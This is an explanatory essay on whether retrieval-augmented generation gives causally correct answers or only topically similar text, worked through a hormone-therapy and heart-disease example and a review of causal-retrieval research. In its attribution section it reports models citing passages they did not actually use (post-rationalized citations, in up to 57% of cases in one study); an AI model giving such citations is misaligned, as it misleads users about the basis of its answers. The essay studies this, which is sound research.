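# Does retrieval-augmented generation ground answers in causal truth or only in topically similar text?

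## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what a causal question asks of it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. A search step fetches passages from a collection of documents and adds them to the model's prompt alongside the question. The model then writes an answer based on the whole prompt. The collection may be Wikipedia, a hospital's guidelines, a company's files or the open web. AI search engines use RAG, as do many chatbots that companies run over their own documents. The answers often include links to the passages as citations.

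*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Lewis and colleagues called this store parametric memory. People cannot easily correct a fact stored there or trace its source, so they coupled a model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, which people can read and replace. On real questions that users had typed into Google, their best version gave the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best memory-only model in the comparison, which was many times larger. Human judges also compared 452 pairs of machine-written quiz clues and found the retrieval system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and a memory-only model's in 7.1%.

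Most of those test questions asked for a name, a date or a place, so a passage containing that detail was enough to answer them. Questions about causes are harder to answer by finding a single sentence.

### From documents to a prompt

Before it handles any questions, the software splits every document into short passages, which it only has to do once. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these embeddings in an index built for fast search.

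When a question arrives, an embedding model also turns it into a list of numbers. The system ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's, keeps the top k (Lewis and colleagues trained with k at 5 or 10), and gives them to the model, which generates an answer. In the original design, the model read one passage at a time together with the question, and the system combined the results, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. Most current systems put all k passages into one prompt.

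The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If one draws the two embeddings as arrows from the same starting point, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's, each a list of numbers. The dot product q · p is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each length, |q| or |p|, is the square root of the sum of that list's squared entries. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

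A toy example with two numbers per text shows how the ranking can go wrong. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single one has a clear meaning.) The first number measures how much a text concerns menopause and hormones, and the second how much it concerns heart disease. The question is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. One passage, at (4, 3), is a general page that mentions both subjects but doesn't answer the question. Another, at (0, 1), comes from a clinical trial's results and compares heart attacks in "the active group" and "the placebo group". It doesn't name the drug, because the splitting step left the name in the previous chunk.

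| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic, no answer | (4, 3) | (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 | 0.96 |
| Answer-bearing | (0, 1) | (3×0 + 4×1) / (5×1) = 4/5 | 0.80 |

The wrong passage ranks first, and with k = 1 the model receives only that passage. This example uses invented numbers and shows only that such an error can happen, but splitting text is a real problem. *CausalRAG* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the loss of links between neighboring sentences as one of the main weaknesses of ordinary RAG.

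Lewis and colleagues ranked by the dot product, without dividing by the lengths. In the toy case, this gives the same order as cosine, with dot products of 24 and 4. But if the answer-bearing arrow were lengthened to (0, 10), its dot product would rise from 4 to 40 and the order would reverse, while its cosine would stay at 0.80. The two measures give the same ranking when every embedding has length 1.

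Neither formula has a term for whether p answers q, so any such signal must come from the embedding model's training. Lewis and colleagues used a retriever trained on trivia questions and passages that contained their answers, so closeness in its index was a more useful signal than a shared topic alone. But training on trivia seems unlikely to teach a retriever to rank a randomized trial above a press release on the same drug. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the record of a September 2025 research seminar, that developers typically optimize retrievers only for relevance to the query, and that such retrievers may return text that is on topic but unhelpful or even misleading.

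The same seminar report calls the fixed sequence of searching and then answering "naive RAG" and contrasts it with newer systems in which the model can start further searches while it writes. Another common addition is a reranker, a second, slower model that reads the question and a passage together and reorders the first results. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) credits rerankers with better precision than embedding similarity alone. However, a reranker can't recover a passage that the first search didn't return.

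### What makes a question causal

Does menopausal hormone therapy lower the risk of heart disease? The therapy replaces estrogen and progesterone, which fall to low levels around menopause, and doctors prescribe it for hot flashes and related symptoms. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* counts this question among the best-known cases in which observational studies, where researchers track what people choose to do, produced different results from randomized trials, where researchers assign treatment at random.

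Three different questions hide in ordinary talk about hormones and the heart.

"Do women who take hormones get less heart disease than women who do not?" is a question about an association. Anyone with good records can answer it by counting cases and comparing two rates, P(disease | takes hormones) and P(disease | does not).

Whether giving women hormones would change how many of them get heart disease is a question about an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of disease under this intervention as P(disease | do(hormones)), where "do" means that someone sets the treatment from outside. It can differ considerably from P(disease | hormones), the probability of disease among women who are observed to take hormones.

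The counterfactual question is about a case that has already happened. For example, if a woman took hormones for five years and then had a heart attack, the question is whether she would have had it without them. Nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the hormones, and even a perfect trial gives only averages for groups, so an answer about her needs further assumptions about how the treatment works. Asking what caused her heart attack is usually the same question, because saying the hormones caused it means that she would not have had it without them.

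Questions about interventions and counterfactuals are causal questions. The running question is about an intervention, because "lower" describes something the therapy does. A passage that reports an association can look like an answer to this question but may not be one, most often because of confounding.

A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. Suppose that hormones have no effect on the heart but wealth does. In this invented example, 2% of well-off women and 6% of poorer women develop heart disease over ten years, whether or not they take hormones. Suppose also that well-off women are more likely to take hormones.

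| Group | Well-off | Poorer | Total cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users | 800 women, 16 cases | 200 women, 12 cases | 28 | 2.8% |
| 1,000 non-users | 200 women, 4 cases | 800 women, 48 cases | 52 | 5.2% |

Users have little more than half the rate of heart disease of non-users, even though the tablets have done nothing. A sentence reporting that users had lower rates would still be accurate. The difference disappears if researchers compare well-off women only with other well-off women, and poorer women only with other poorer women. This adjustment works for confounders the researchers have thought of and measured. Assigning the tablets at random also deals with the other confounders, because on average it puts the same mix of women in both groups. With 500 well-off and 500 poorer women in each group, both groups would have 40 cases.

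Confounders in real studies of hormone therapy are easy to name but hard to measure. In *Hormone therapy use for hot flashes and night sweats*, Trani's university news article on a recent observational study, Rebecca Thurston, one of the study's senior researchers, lists race, ethnicity, socioeconomic position and access to healthcare among the differences between users and non-users that the study could not fully address. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* adds patients' ideas about youth and femininity, which affect the choice to take hormones and may be associated with unmeasured influences on health.

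### Five passages and two scores

Imagine a small collection with five passages on the subject, each modeled on a real source.

- **General explainer.** The NHS's *About hormone replacement therapy (HRT)* describes which hormones the treatment replaces and which symptoms it can help.
- **Cohort study.** Researchers followed women with hot flashes for years and compared heart disease in those who started hormones and those who did not, which is the study in Trani's article.
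- **Randomized trial.** The Women's Health Initiative's *WHI responds to FDA removal of black box warning on hormonal therapies* (2025) restates the results of large American trials that assigned women by chance to hormone tablets or a placebo.
- **Cholesterol mechanism.** *Long-Term Changes to Cardiovascular Biomarkers After Hormone Therapy* (2025) reports LDL cholesterol and other markers in blood samples from women in those trials.
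- **Analysis by age.** *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Diseases in Women With Vasomotor Symptoms* (2025) takes the trial participants who had hot flashes and estimates the effect on heart and artery disease separately for women in their fifties, sixties and seventies.

All five passages are on topic, but only the trial and the analysis by age are answer-bearing, meaning that they contain information needed to answer correctly. Both compare randomly assigned groups and count the outcome in question. The analysis by age matters because a single average can hide different effects in different women. The explainer is about symptoms, and the cohort study does not rule out confounding. The cholesterol passage is the most misleading because its randomized comparison is good causal evidence, but only about cholesterol. Whether a change in cholesterol leads to fewer heart attacks depends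 on everything else the hormones do in the body.

Suppose the search returns three passages: the explainer, the cohort study and the cholesterol mechanism. This is plausible. For instance, Penn State's news article on the cholesterol study presents the findings as possible benefits for heart health, in words that the search would probably rank as very similar to the question.

Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved passages that are answer-bearing, here 0/3. Retrieval recall is the share of answer-bearing passages that the search retrieved, here 0/2. Raising k to 5 would retrieve the whole collection and bring recall to 2/2, but precision would reach only 2/5, and the model would have to distinguish the two answer-bearing passages from the three that are not.

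Both scores depend on who labels the passages and how. If a grader asks only whether a passage is on topic, the same three results have a precision of 3/3 and a recall of 3/5. A search engine could therefore score very well on topical relevance and still fail this question completely. Experts could also disagree about the stricter labels. According to Trani, no trial has specifically tested whether hormones taken for symptoms during the menopause transition affect cardiovascular events, so for a woman at that stage of life a reasonable grader might count the cohort study as answer-bearing. Precision and recall would then both be 1/3.

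Wang and colleagues define "context precision" as the proportion of passages causally related to the question among the retrieved passages that belong to a reference set, so their precision scores measure a different quantity from those of a standard search benchmark. Their example is a question about how an article defines AI. Ordinary RAG tends to retrieve every definition the article cites, when only the author's own definition is wanted. This shows that an on-topic passage can fail to answer the question, but the example doesn't involve causation.

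### Support, reliance and truth

Suppose the model receives the three retrieved passages and answers, "Yes, hormone therapy lowers the risk of heart disease," citing the cohort study. We can check this answer separately for support (whether the study backs it), reliance (whether the model would have answered differently without the study), and truth (whether hormone therapy does lower the risk).

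Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, give the standard test of whether a source supports a statement. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The researchers explicitly do not judge whether s is a fact, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate check.

Whether a model relied on a document is itself a causal question, because it concerns what made the model write its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal influence on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from its parametric memory, then cite a passage that agrees. The citation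 is correct even though the passage had no part in the answer. They call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the term corroborative attribution for support and contributive attribution for reliance.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on retrieved passages by changing the evidence in them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. They could then tell that a model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, or had answered from memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory. These rates are far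 below 57%, but that figure came from different models and a different test. The rate also depends on the test's design. For one model, it rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false dates got further from the true ones.

Abbas and colleagues then ran an automatic support checker, a model that judges whether one text implies another, and found that it separated remembered claims from the rest no better than chance. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. This makes sense for ordinary use but fits their experiment less well, because they had edited the remembered value out of every passage. A sound checker should have rejected those claims. This one missed the contradiction, so the result shows a flaw in the checker as well as being evidence that support scores are a poor guide to whether a model relied on the passage it cites.

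A blunter way to look for influence is to remove a whole passage and see how the answer changes, as Faizan and Alharthi (2026) do for each passage in *ProvenAI*. They also score correctness and citations separately. On 7,405 questions that required facts from more than one document, their system's citations matched the expected sources with an average score of 71.55%, and 53.53% of its answers counted as correct. Some of that gap may come from correct answers worded differently from the answer key. They measured influence only in individual examples. In one, a cited passage had little effect on the output and seven uncited ones shifted it, though their method sets its threshold so that about half the passages will normally count as influential.

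An answer can also be true without support from the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the Google questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

The answer about hormones can also pass both the support test and the reliance test and still be false. Suppose the cohort passage contains the sentence "Hormone therapy lowers the risk of heart disease," and the model repeats that claim. The answer passes the support test because the passage states it. If the model answers that hormones raise the risk when "lowers" is changed to "raises" in the passage, the original answer passes the reliance test too. As a general claim, it is still false according to the best available evidence. In the Women's Health Initiative trials, oral hormone therapy did not prevent heart attacks in women aged 50 to 79. The error was already in the passage, which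 presented an association as an effect.

Real documents can lead to this mistake even when they are carefully written. Trani writes in one paragraph that the analysis suggested starting therapy "reduced the risk" of cardiovascular events among women with symptoms. In other paragraphs, he warns that the study was not a randomized trial and that its findings do not support using hormones to prevent heart disease. If the article is split into 100-word chunks, the result and those warnings end up in different passages, each embedded and ranked separately.

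## Four views on whether retrieval supplies causal truth

Researchers could disagree about what to blame for the wrong answer about hormone therapy. Some would blame the search because it returned no trial, but they would disagree about whether it needs a map of causes and effects or just needs to be better at finding sources. Others would blame the text, because its author wrote "reduced the risk" about an observational study. Someone who takes grounding to mean agreement with a cited source could reply that the grounding worked and the source was wrong.

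We can call these the causal-structure view, the better-search view, the testimony view and the attribution view. They overlap, since someone can think both that search misses too many trials and that the trials it finds are less conclusive than they appear.

### The causal-structure view

On this view, similarity search looks for the wrong relation between a question and a passage. It returns text similar to the question, but a passage about a cause may have little in common with a question about its effect, so the search needs some representation of what causes what.

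*Retrieving Potential Causes from a Query Event* (Datta, Ganguly and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper to separate causal relevance from topical relevance, published the year RAG got its name. A topically relevant document is about the event in the query, while a causally relevant one describes something that may have led to it. If someone searches for "pound drop", the top results will describe the fall in the currency and may never mention Brexit. For a query about the assassination of Osama bin Laden, the paper gives a news item on a rumor that he had died of typhoid as an example of topical relevance, and an article in which the United States blames him for the September 11 attacks as an example of causal relevance.

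Datta and colleagues' method searches for the event, finds the words that are common in the top results, and searches again with those words added. It then gives more weight to words that are frequent in the new results but rare in the first ones. For the resignation of the Indian politician Shashi Tharoor, this added words such as "tweet" and "equity", which pointed to an earlier dispute over the ownership of a cricket team. The researchers compared the method with older ones on 20 news events and 303,291 articles from an Indian newspaper. They also tried adding words such as "cause", "reason" and "trigger" to the queries.

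| Search method | Share of top five results judged causally relevant | The same, with cause words added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain keyword search | 29.1% | 17.5% |
| Query expanded from the top results | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Query expanded from lower-ranked results | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| Datta and colleagues' method | 41.0% | not tested |

The cause words made every older method worse. Datta and colleagues say this happened because most of the relevant articles do not contain such words. For example, a reporter writing about September 11 had no reason to use the word "cause" about a death that came years later.

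The advantage of the new method is harder to interpret. Datta and colleagues left out events whose cause appears in the same article as the event, and they tuned each method on the 20 queries they tested it on. The table therefore shows each method's best results on hand-picked hard cases, and we can't infer from it how often ordinary search fails on causal questions. Assessors also marked an article as relevant if it described a potential cause, without having to establish that it was the real one.

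Wang and colleagues brought the idea to RAG with CausalRAG, which extracts a graph from the documents and follows its links. They argue that the information a question needs is often "not semantically similar but rather causally relevant". Khatibi, Wang and Rahmani (2025), in *CDF-RAG*, also object that answers from "correlation-driven retrieval" can agree with the retrieved text but leave out how the cause produces the effect. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces a system called CF-RAG. The paper's abstract calls the problem the "Correlation Trap" and argues that existing systems cannot tell decisive evidence from misleading evidence that is heavily correlated.

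As an example, Khatibi and colleagues write that linking high body mass index to heart disease may be accurate but is incomplete without the steps in between, such as high blood pressure or insulin resistance. This is a fair complaint if the reader wants an explanation, but it is less clear that the steps help someone who wants to know whether a treatment works. The Women's Health Initiative trials compared heart attacks in two randomly assigned groups, and that comparison is informative even if nobody knows the mechanism. A search that favors mechanisms could well rank the cholesterol passage above the trial.

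### Diapers, beer and the word "causal"

Wang and colleagues illustrate their argument with diapers and beer, which they say have no semantic relation but "may exhibit a causal connection" in the real world. This is an odd example, because it is best known as a story about correlated purchases. Rao (1998) told it that way in the Forbes article *Birth of a legend*, and people have variously attributed the story to Wal-Mart and other chains.

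The beer and diapers story seems to have started with sales records from Osco Drug, an American drugstore chain. The Register (2006), drawing on Daniel Power's research, reports that a group at the data company Teradata examined 1.2 million shopping baskets in 1992 and found that customers tended to buy beer and diapers together between 5 and 7 p.m. Kohavi (2000), in *Origin of "diapers and beer"*, tracked down the analyst who ran the queries, and dates them to 1990. She was looking for products that sell alongside baby items, which are especially profitable. She told him she found the pattern interesting but didn't think it was significant. A source in TDWI's *Beer and Diapers Impossible Correlation* (2016) confirms that the analysis took place, but says the explanations people later attached to it lacked "a rigorous statistical basis".

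A causal claim would be that buying diapers makes people buy beer, so a discount on diapers would raise beer sales. The analyst's queries counted purchases, so they could show at most that P(beer | diapers) is higher than P(beer). Parents shopping on their way home from work would produce that pattern even if neither purchase affected the other.

A second problem with the example is that similarity search compares a question with a passage, so it matters little whether diapers resemble beer. A question about why diaper buyers also buy beer contains both words, and almost any passage that tells the story would too, so an ordinary search should find one easily. The pound and Brexit are a much better example because the question contains only the effect and the useful article may contain only the cause.

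"Causal" has several meanings in this literature. For Datta and colleagues, a causally relevant document describes possible causes of an event. For others, it is a document that contains the answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *From Association to Causation*, write that similarity identifies association, whereas users need the document that "causally contains the answer". Their example query is about how to assess the security of cross-border data transfers, which is not a causal question. The search had ranked a document about data in cars above the national guideline on such transfers because the car document repeated more of the query's words. Their fix sets aside the keywords that a document shares with the query and scores it on the rest. This moved the guideline from sixth place into the top three in a collection of 471 documents, but the method did worse than plain similarity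 on three public search benchmarks. Liu and colleagues draw a causal graph relating a query, a document and an ideal answer, but they state that they use it as motivation and estimate no causal effects.

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) likewise describes ordinary RAG as estimating an "observational correlation", and gives the example of an outdated document that shares keywords with the query. It proposes varying the user's question and favoring documents that lead to the same answer each time, and presents this as an approximation of Pearl's do-operator. But because the method intervenes on the question, it can reveal what makes the system change its answer, not what hormones do to the heart.

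These are all real search problems, and fixing them would help with causal questions and many others. But none of the fixes would by itself make a system favor a randomized trial over a cohort study.

### The better-search view

If the problem is that the search missed the passage with the answer, it may have little to do with causation. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), both at Google, make a general version of this argument in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, though they don't discuss causal questions in particular. They write that most earlier work measured how relevant the retrieved text was to the question. They think researchers should instead measure whether the text is sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer.

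One of their questions is which famous laboratory had a room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that a typing mistake or a moved page can cause the error is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while a passage that names CERN is sufficient. The general explainer about hormones fails in the same way as the passage about typing mistakes, and the room 404 question clearly doesn't need a causal graph.

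Their repairs are ordinary. A developer can check whether the retrieved text is sufficient before the model answers, retrieve more text or rerank it, and have the system decline to answer when the signals are poor. The sufficiency check seems feasible, since a well-prompted language model matched human experts' labels at least 93% of the time on 115 pairs of questions and retrieved texts.

The history of causality-driven search somewhat supports this view. The Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation, which runs shared tests for search researchers, held a contest on the task in 2020 and 2021 using the newspaper collection. One entry, *Causality Detection for Causality-driven Adhoc Information Retrieval Task* (Lin and Zhang, 2020), looked for cause-and-effect statements in the first results and used them to expand the query. The method picked up some critical words but was not precise enough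 to beat the baselines.

Dalal, Gupta and Binaei (*A Semantic Search Pipeline for Causality-driven Adhoc Information Retrieval*, 2021) won the following year by adding together the scores from keyword searches and an embedding search. On average, 78% of their top five results were causally relevant, compared with 50% for embedding search on the query title alone. They also tried keeping only articles in which they could detect a matching cause and effect, but dropped this filter because many useful articles came out before the event and so could not mention it.

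The organizers and the winners disagree about how the winning system was trained. In *Overview of the Causality-driven Adhoc Information Retrieval (CAIR) task at FIRE-2021*, Datta, Ganguly and colleagues (2021) describe it as a supervised method trained on a similarity specific to causation. Dalal and colleagues, the winners, call it unsupervised. They used an embedding model trained on ordinary Bing searches and did not train it on the contest's documents or relevance judgments. Dalal and colleagues' description seems safer to follow, and it makes the result a success for general-purpose search.

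However, the contest queries contributed a lot to this success. Each included a short narrative of what a relevant article would contain, and the narrative for the resignation laid out the events that led to it. Dalal and colleagues turned these narratives into search terms. A person who asks why a politician resigned usually doesn't know the reasons already, and Dalal and colleagues name search from the title alone as future work.

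Sufficiency is also an awkward test for causal questions. Rashtchian and Juan count contradictory text as insufficient. If a search returned all five hormone passages, the model would have a cohort study and a trial that disagree, and a rater could reject the set even though a careful reader could get a good answer from it. The cohort study alone might pass, because it clearly states that therapy reduced the risk. The rater is practical because it doesn't need the correct answer, but for the same reason it can rate a definite false statement as sufficient.

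A defender of better search can reasonably reply that a cohort study is not sufficient to answer a question about an intervention, and that a rater that could detect confounding would reject it. If so, the rater is supplying the causal knowledge, and the disagreement with the causal-structure view is mostly about whether this knowledge has to take the form of a graph.

### The testimony view

Even if the search works perfectly, the model still has only someone's report. On the testimony view, retrieval can pass on the causal claims in a text, but it cannot do the work that would show them to be true.

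Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, compare two ways of learning that temperature falls as altitude rises. A scientist can work out the relationship from measurements taken in many cities and mountains, while anyone else can read about it on Wikipedia without measuring anything. They note that the Wikipedia article happens to be correct but other texts may not be, and that a model that learns from text will pick up false statements along with true ones.

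Zečević and colleagues argue that a model can learn causal facts from text, even though a theorem in Pearl's framework seems to rule this out. By that theorem, records of what happened, however many there are, cannot settle what an intervention would do unless one adds causal assumptions. But text also records people's statements, and some of those are about interventions. A model can observe the sentence "chocolate does not produce Nobel prizes, wealth explains both" like any other, and so have the right answer without having done any causal inference.

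Pearl came to a similar conclusion. In 2018 he had placed machine learning on the lowest rung of his "ladder of causation", whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. He told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that this restriction no longer holds, because text may contain information from the two higher rungs and programs can cite it without seeing the underlying data. He compared this to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and learned from books themselves. The philosopher Justin Tiehen adds, in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, that such a system depends entirely on people who can intervene and imagine alternatives, and then write about it.

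Zečević and colleagues wrote about training data, but their reasoning also applies to retrieval. RAG moves the text from the training data into the prompt, which makes the source visible but doesn't change how its author came to believe that hormones protect the heart.

They also make a much bolder conjecture, that a language model gives the right causal answer only where that fact was in its training data. Their own tests fit this poorly. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, 15 questions about short chains of causes, some using invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong" that it can't have read any facts about. It got 13 right, and all 15 after seeing a few worked examples. The testimony view doesn't need the conjecture, since a confounded study is still confounded however well a model reasons from it.

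One might object that this argument would also deny causal knowledge to most doctors, who have never run a trial and know about the effects of drugs by reading. If reading can give a doctor causal knowledge, it is hard to see why it could never support a sound answer from a model. Pearl concedes this in his comparison with teachers and books. What remains of the testimony view is the claim that an answer is as good as the study behind the passage, the assumptions the study needed, and the match between its participants and the person asking. *TRACE* (2026) concludes that when the evidence cannot support the causal quantity someone asks for, the right output is a limited statement that names the missing evidence. More debate can bring in new evidence and expose assumptions, but "exchange alone cannot climb the ladder". A system that had found only the hormone explainer, the cohort study and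 the cholesterol passage should have answered with such a statement.

### The attribution view

One could also argue that RAG is meant only to give answers that a reader can trace to a source, and that whether the source is right is a separate matter.

The standard for this is the "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which has three conditions. The system must supply P, one or more parts of a known collection. The statement s must make sense by itself to a reader who knows when it was said. "He was 25 years old" qualifies only once the context is filled in, as in "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Finally, a typical reader must be willing to affirm "According to P, s" at a chosen level of confidence. A passage with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date is enough, even if it doesn't contain the sentence, because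 the reader can work out his age.

Rashkin and colleagues leave the truth of s aside and treat the source as a reference, assuming that a real system may select its sources for trustworthiness. This narrower scope is reasonable because people can check a statement against a paragraph without the expertise they would need to judge, for example, whether a drug works. The trained annotators in their studies reached moderate to high agreement.

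Advocates of causal retrieval also rely on such measures. Khatibi and colleagues' "groundedness" score rates whether the retrieved content supports the answer, and Wang and colleagues' "faithfulness" score rates agreement with the reference documents. An answer can score high on either and still make a false claim about causes.

Filling in the context can make the test stricter for causal answers, because "It lowers the risk" has to become a full statement about particular hormones and particular women. If the user is 65 and has no symptoms, a study of women with hot flashes may not support the statement about her.

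Inference across passages is riskier. Subtracting one correct date from another gives a correct answer, but combining correct causal claims may not. Suppose one passage reports that hormones lower LDL cholesterol and another that lowering LDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Many readers would probably accept that, according to these passages, hormones prevent heart attacks. That conclusion could be false even if both passages are correct, because hormones also have other effects on the body.

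The assumption that the source is a reference suits an encyclopedia or a company handbook better than it suits medical research. A system given the five hormone passages could answer that therapy reduces cardiovascular risk and cite the cohort study, or answer that it does not prevent heart attacks and cite the trials. Both answers would be attributable. A person deciding whether to take the tablets needs to choose between them, but the attribution standard leaves that choice to whoever selects the sources.

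### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about words, and some is about what to expect of a search tool. The rest concerns five questions that evidence can help answer.

- How often does similarity search find answer-bearing passages for causal questions? The causal-structure view needs more than a low rate. It needs causal questions to do worse than other questions that are equally hard to search for.
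- What do models do with a mixed set of passages? If a model given both the cohort study and the trial reliably prefers the trial, then low retrieval precision does little harm. If it follows whichever passage sounds more like an answer, the wording and order of the results matter a great deal.
- Do ordinary repairs close the gap? The better-search view predicts that combined keyword and embedding search, rerankers, sufficiency checks and stronger models will be enough, with no causal graph anywhere in the system.
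- What can a passage establish about a cause, and for which people? The testimony view predicts errors that no improvement in search can remove, because they were in the studies or arose when someone applied a sound study to the wrong person.
- Do causal graphs and counterfactual checks add anything beyond what the same effort would buy elsewhere? A fair test would give an ordinary system the same documents and as many calls to the language model. It would also score answers against what is known about the world, since a graph that a model has extracted from documents may only repeat their authors' mistakes in the form of arrows.

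## How often similarity search finds the passages that answer the question

Testing the causal-structure view requires comparing causal questions with equally hard questions of other kinds, and each existing study makes only part of that comparison. Two studies involve causes. One looks for the sentence that prompted someone to ask a question, and the other looks for an event's cause or effect. The largest study, which is in medicine, and several studies of embeddings test whether search finds the needed information, regardless of the kind of question.

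### The sentence that prompted a question

In *Backtracing*, Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues at Stanford (2024; not the Wang and colleagues who built CausalRAG) tested whether search systems could find the sentence in a text that provoked a given question. They wanted to help lecturers and writers see where they confuse people. In one example, a student asks whether projecting a point several times still leads to the same point. A search by meaning returns details about projection matrices, but the student was reacting to the lecturer's remark that projecting twice gives the same answer as projecting once.

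The team built three test collections. The first has 210 YouTube comments on MIT mathematics lectures, whose transcripts average 526 sentences. Two of the researchers marked the sentences that prompted each comment, and they chose the same sentences 70% of the time on the 20 comments they both marked. The second has 1,382 questions that crowdworkers wrote while reading news articles of about 19 sentences. The third has 671 conversations in which a speaker shows anger or another emotion, and the task is to find the turn that caused it.

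Before testing any search method, the researchers used an embedding model to measure each question's similarity to the true cause and to the highest-scoring sentence in the text. The difference between the two scores is zero when the true cause is itself the most similar sentence. If the cause scores 0.3 and another sentence scores 0.7, for example, the difference is 0.4 and similarity search will return the wrong sentence. The true causes had low similarity to the questions in all three collections. The difference was smallest for news articles and larger for lectures and conversations.

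They then tested how often each method had a true cause among its top three results.

| Method | Lectures | News articles | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3% | 21% | 31% |
| Keyword search | 15% | 65% | 35% |
| Embedding search | 40% | 75% | 37% |
| Embedding search with a reranker | 44% | 85% | 21% |
| Language model scoring (GPT-J) | 42% | 85% | 65% |

The last method ranks each sentence by how probable a language model finds the question after reading it.

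The conversation scores for the similarity methods are probably misleading. All of these methods, even a crude one that counts differing letters, ranked the right turn first only 1% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. Wang and colleagues describe the searched text as all the turns of the conversation, which would include the emotional turn used as the query. The methods were probably returning the query, because any sentence is most similar to itself. This would also exaggerate the difference between the true cause and the most similar sentence.

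The lecture result is more trustworthy. The best score, 44%, is far better than chance in a text of 526 sentences, but the search still missed the cause more than half the time. A method borrowed from causal inference removes a sentence from the text and measures how much less probable the question becomes. Its best version did worse on lectures, scoring 21%, although it could only consider 20 sentences at a time.

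The systems tested are also old. The newest, GPT-3.5 from 2023, picked the right lecture sentence first 15% of the time. The test was also to find what caused a question, which is different from what answers it. For example, the remark that prompted the student's question about projections may not answer it. The study shows that a sentence can be causally connected to a question without being close to it in meaning, but this depends on how people ask. Embedding search found the cause in its top three results for 75% of the news readers' questions, which were short and usually mentioned the event the reader was curious about.

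### From an explosion to its effects

*Causal Retrieval via Semantic Regularization* (Shin, Choi and Hwang, 2025) came closer to testing search for causes and effects. It used e-CARE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence describes a cause and the other its effect. The retriever gets one sentence and has to find the other.

One query reads, "An explosion of Sulfides occurred in the factory." The correct match describes workers suffering eye irritation and suffocation, but dense passage retrieval (DPR) returned a sentence about a production facility that caught fire in February 2003. DPR is a standard embedding retriever, and Lewis and colleagues used its design in the original RAG system. Shin and colleagues had trained the retriever tested here on the same cause-and-effect pairs as their own method.

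When the collection contained only the 2,136 test sentences, DPR ranked the right effect first for 36.3% of causes. This fell to 16.0% after the researchers added 2 million Wikipedia sentences. In the other direction, from effect to cause, it fell from 39.4% to 17.3%. The researchers inspected 50 of the failures and attributed 22 of them (44%) to "semantic drift", meaning that the retriever had chosen a sentence with a similar meaning but no causal connection. With only 50 cases inspected, the true share of all failures could plausibly be from about 30% to 58%.

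This shows that similar sentences can outrank causally related ones, but it doesn't show that causes are especially hard to find. Adding 2 million sentences makes any search harder, and the researchers did not run the same test on pairs with other relationships. The scoring is also strict, because only one sentence counts as correct. A factory explosion could well leave a facility burned and badly damaged, so the sentence about the fire is a reasonable guess at an effect, even though it describes a different event.

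### Training a retriever on causes

Shin and colleagues tried to fix the problem with Cawai, a retriever that trains one embedding model for causes and another for effects. A third embedding model stays frozen, so its embeddings preserve each sentence's original meaning.

Training tries to minimize two kinds of penalty, or loss. The causal loss for a cause i is

L = −log( exp(s(cᵢ, eᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(cᵢ, eⱼ)) )

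Here cᵢ is the cause's new embedding, eᵢ is the frozen embedding of its effect, and s is cosine similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over all the effects in the training batch. The loss is small when the cause is much closer to its own effect than to the others. Suppose a batch has only two effects, and the cause has a similarity of 0.8 to its own effect and 0.2 to the other. The fraction is then about 0.65 and the loss about 0.44. If the similarities were swapped, the loss would be about 1.04, and training would push the cause toward its own effect.

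The regularization loss has the same form but compares the cause's new embedding with the frozen embeddings of the causes. It is small when the new embedding is closest to the frozen embedding of the same sentence. Training therefore pushes the embedding of the sentence about sulfides toward that of the injured workers while keeping it recognizable as a sentence about an explosion. The same two losses apply to effects, with the roles of cause and effect swapped.

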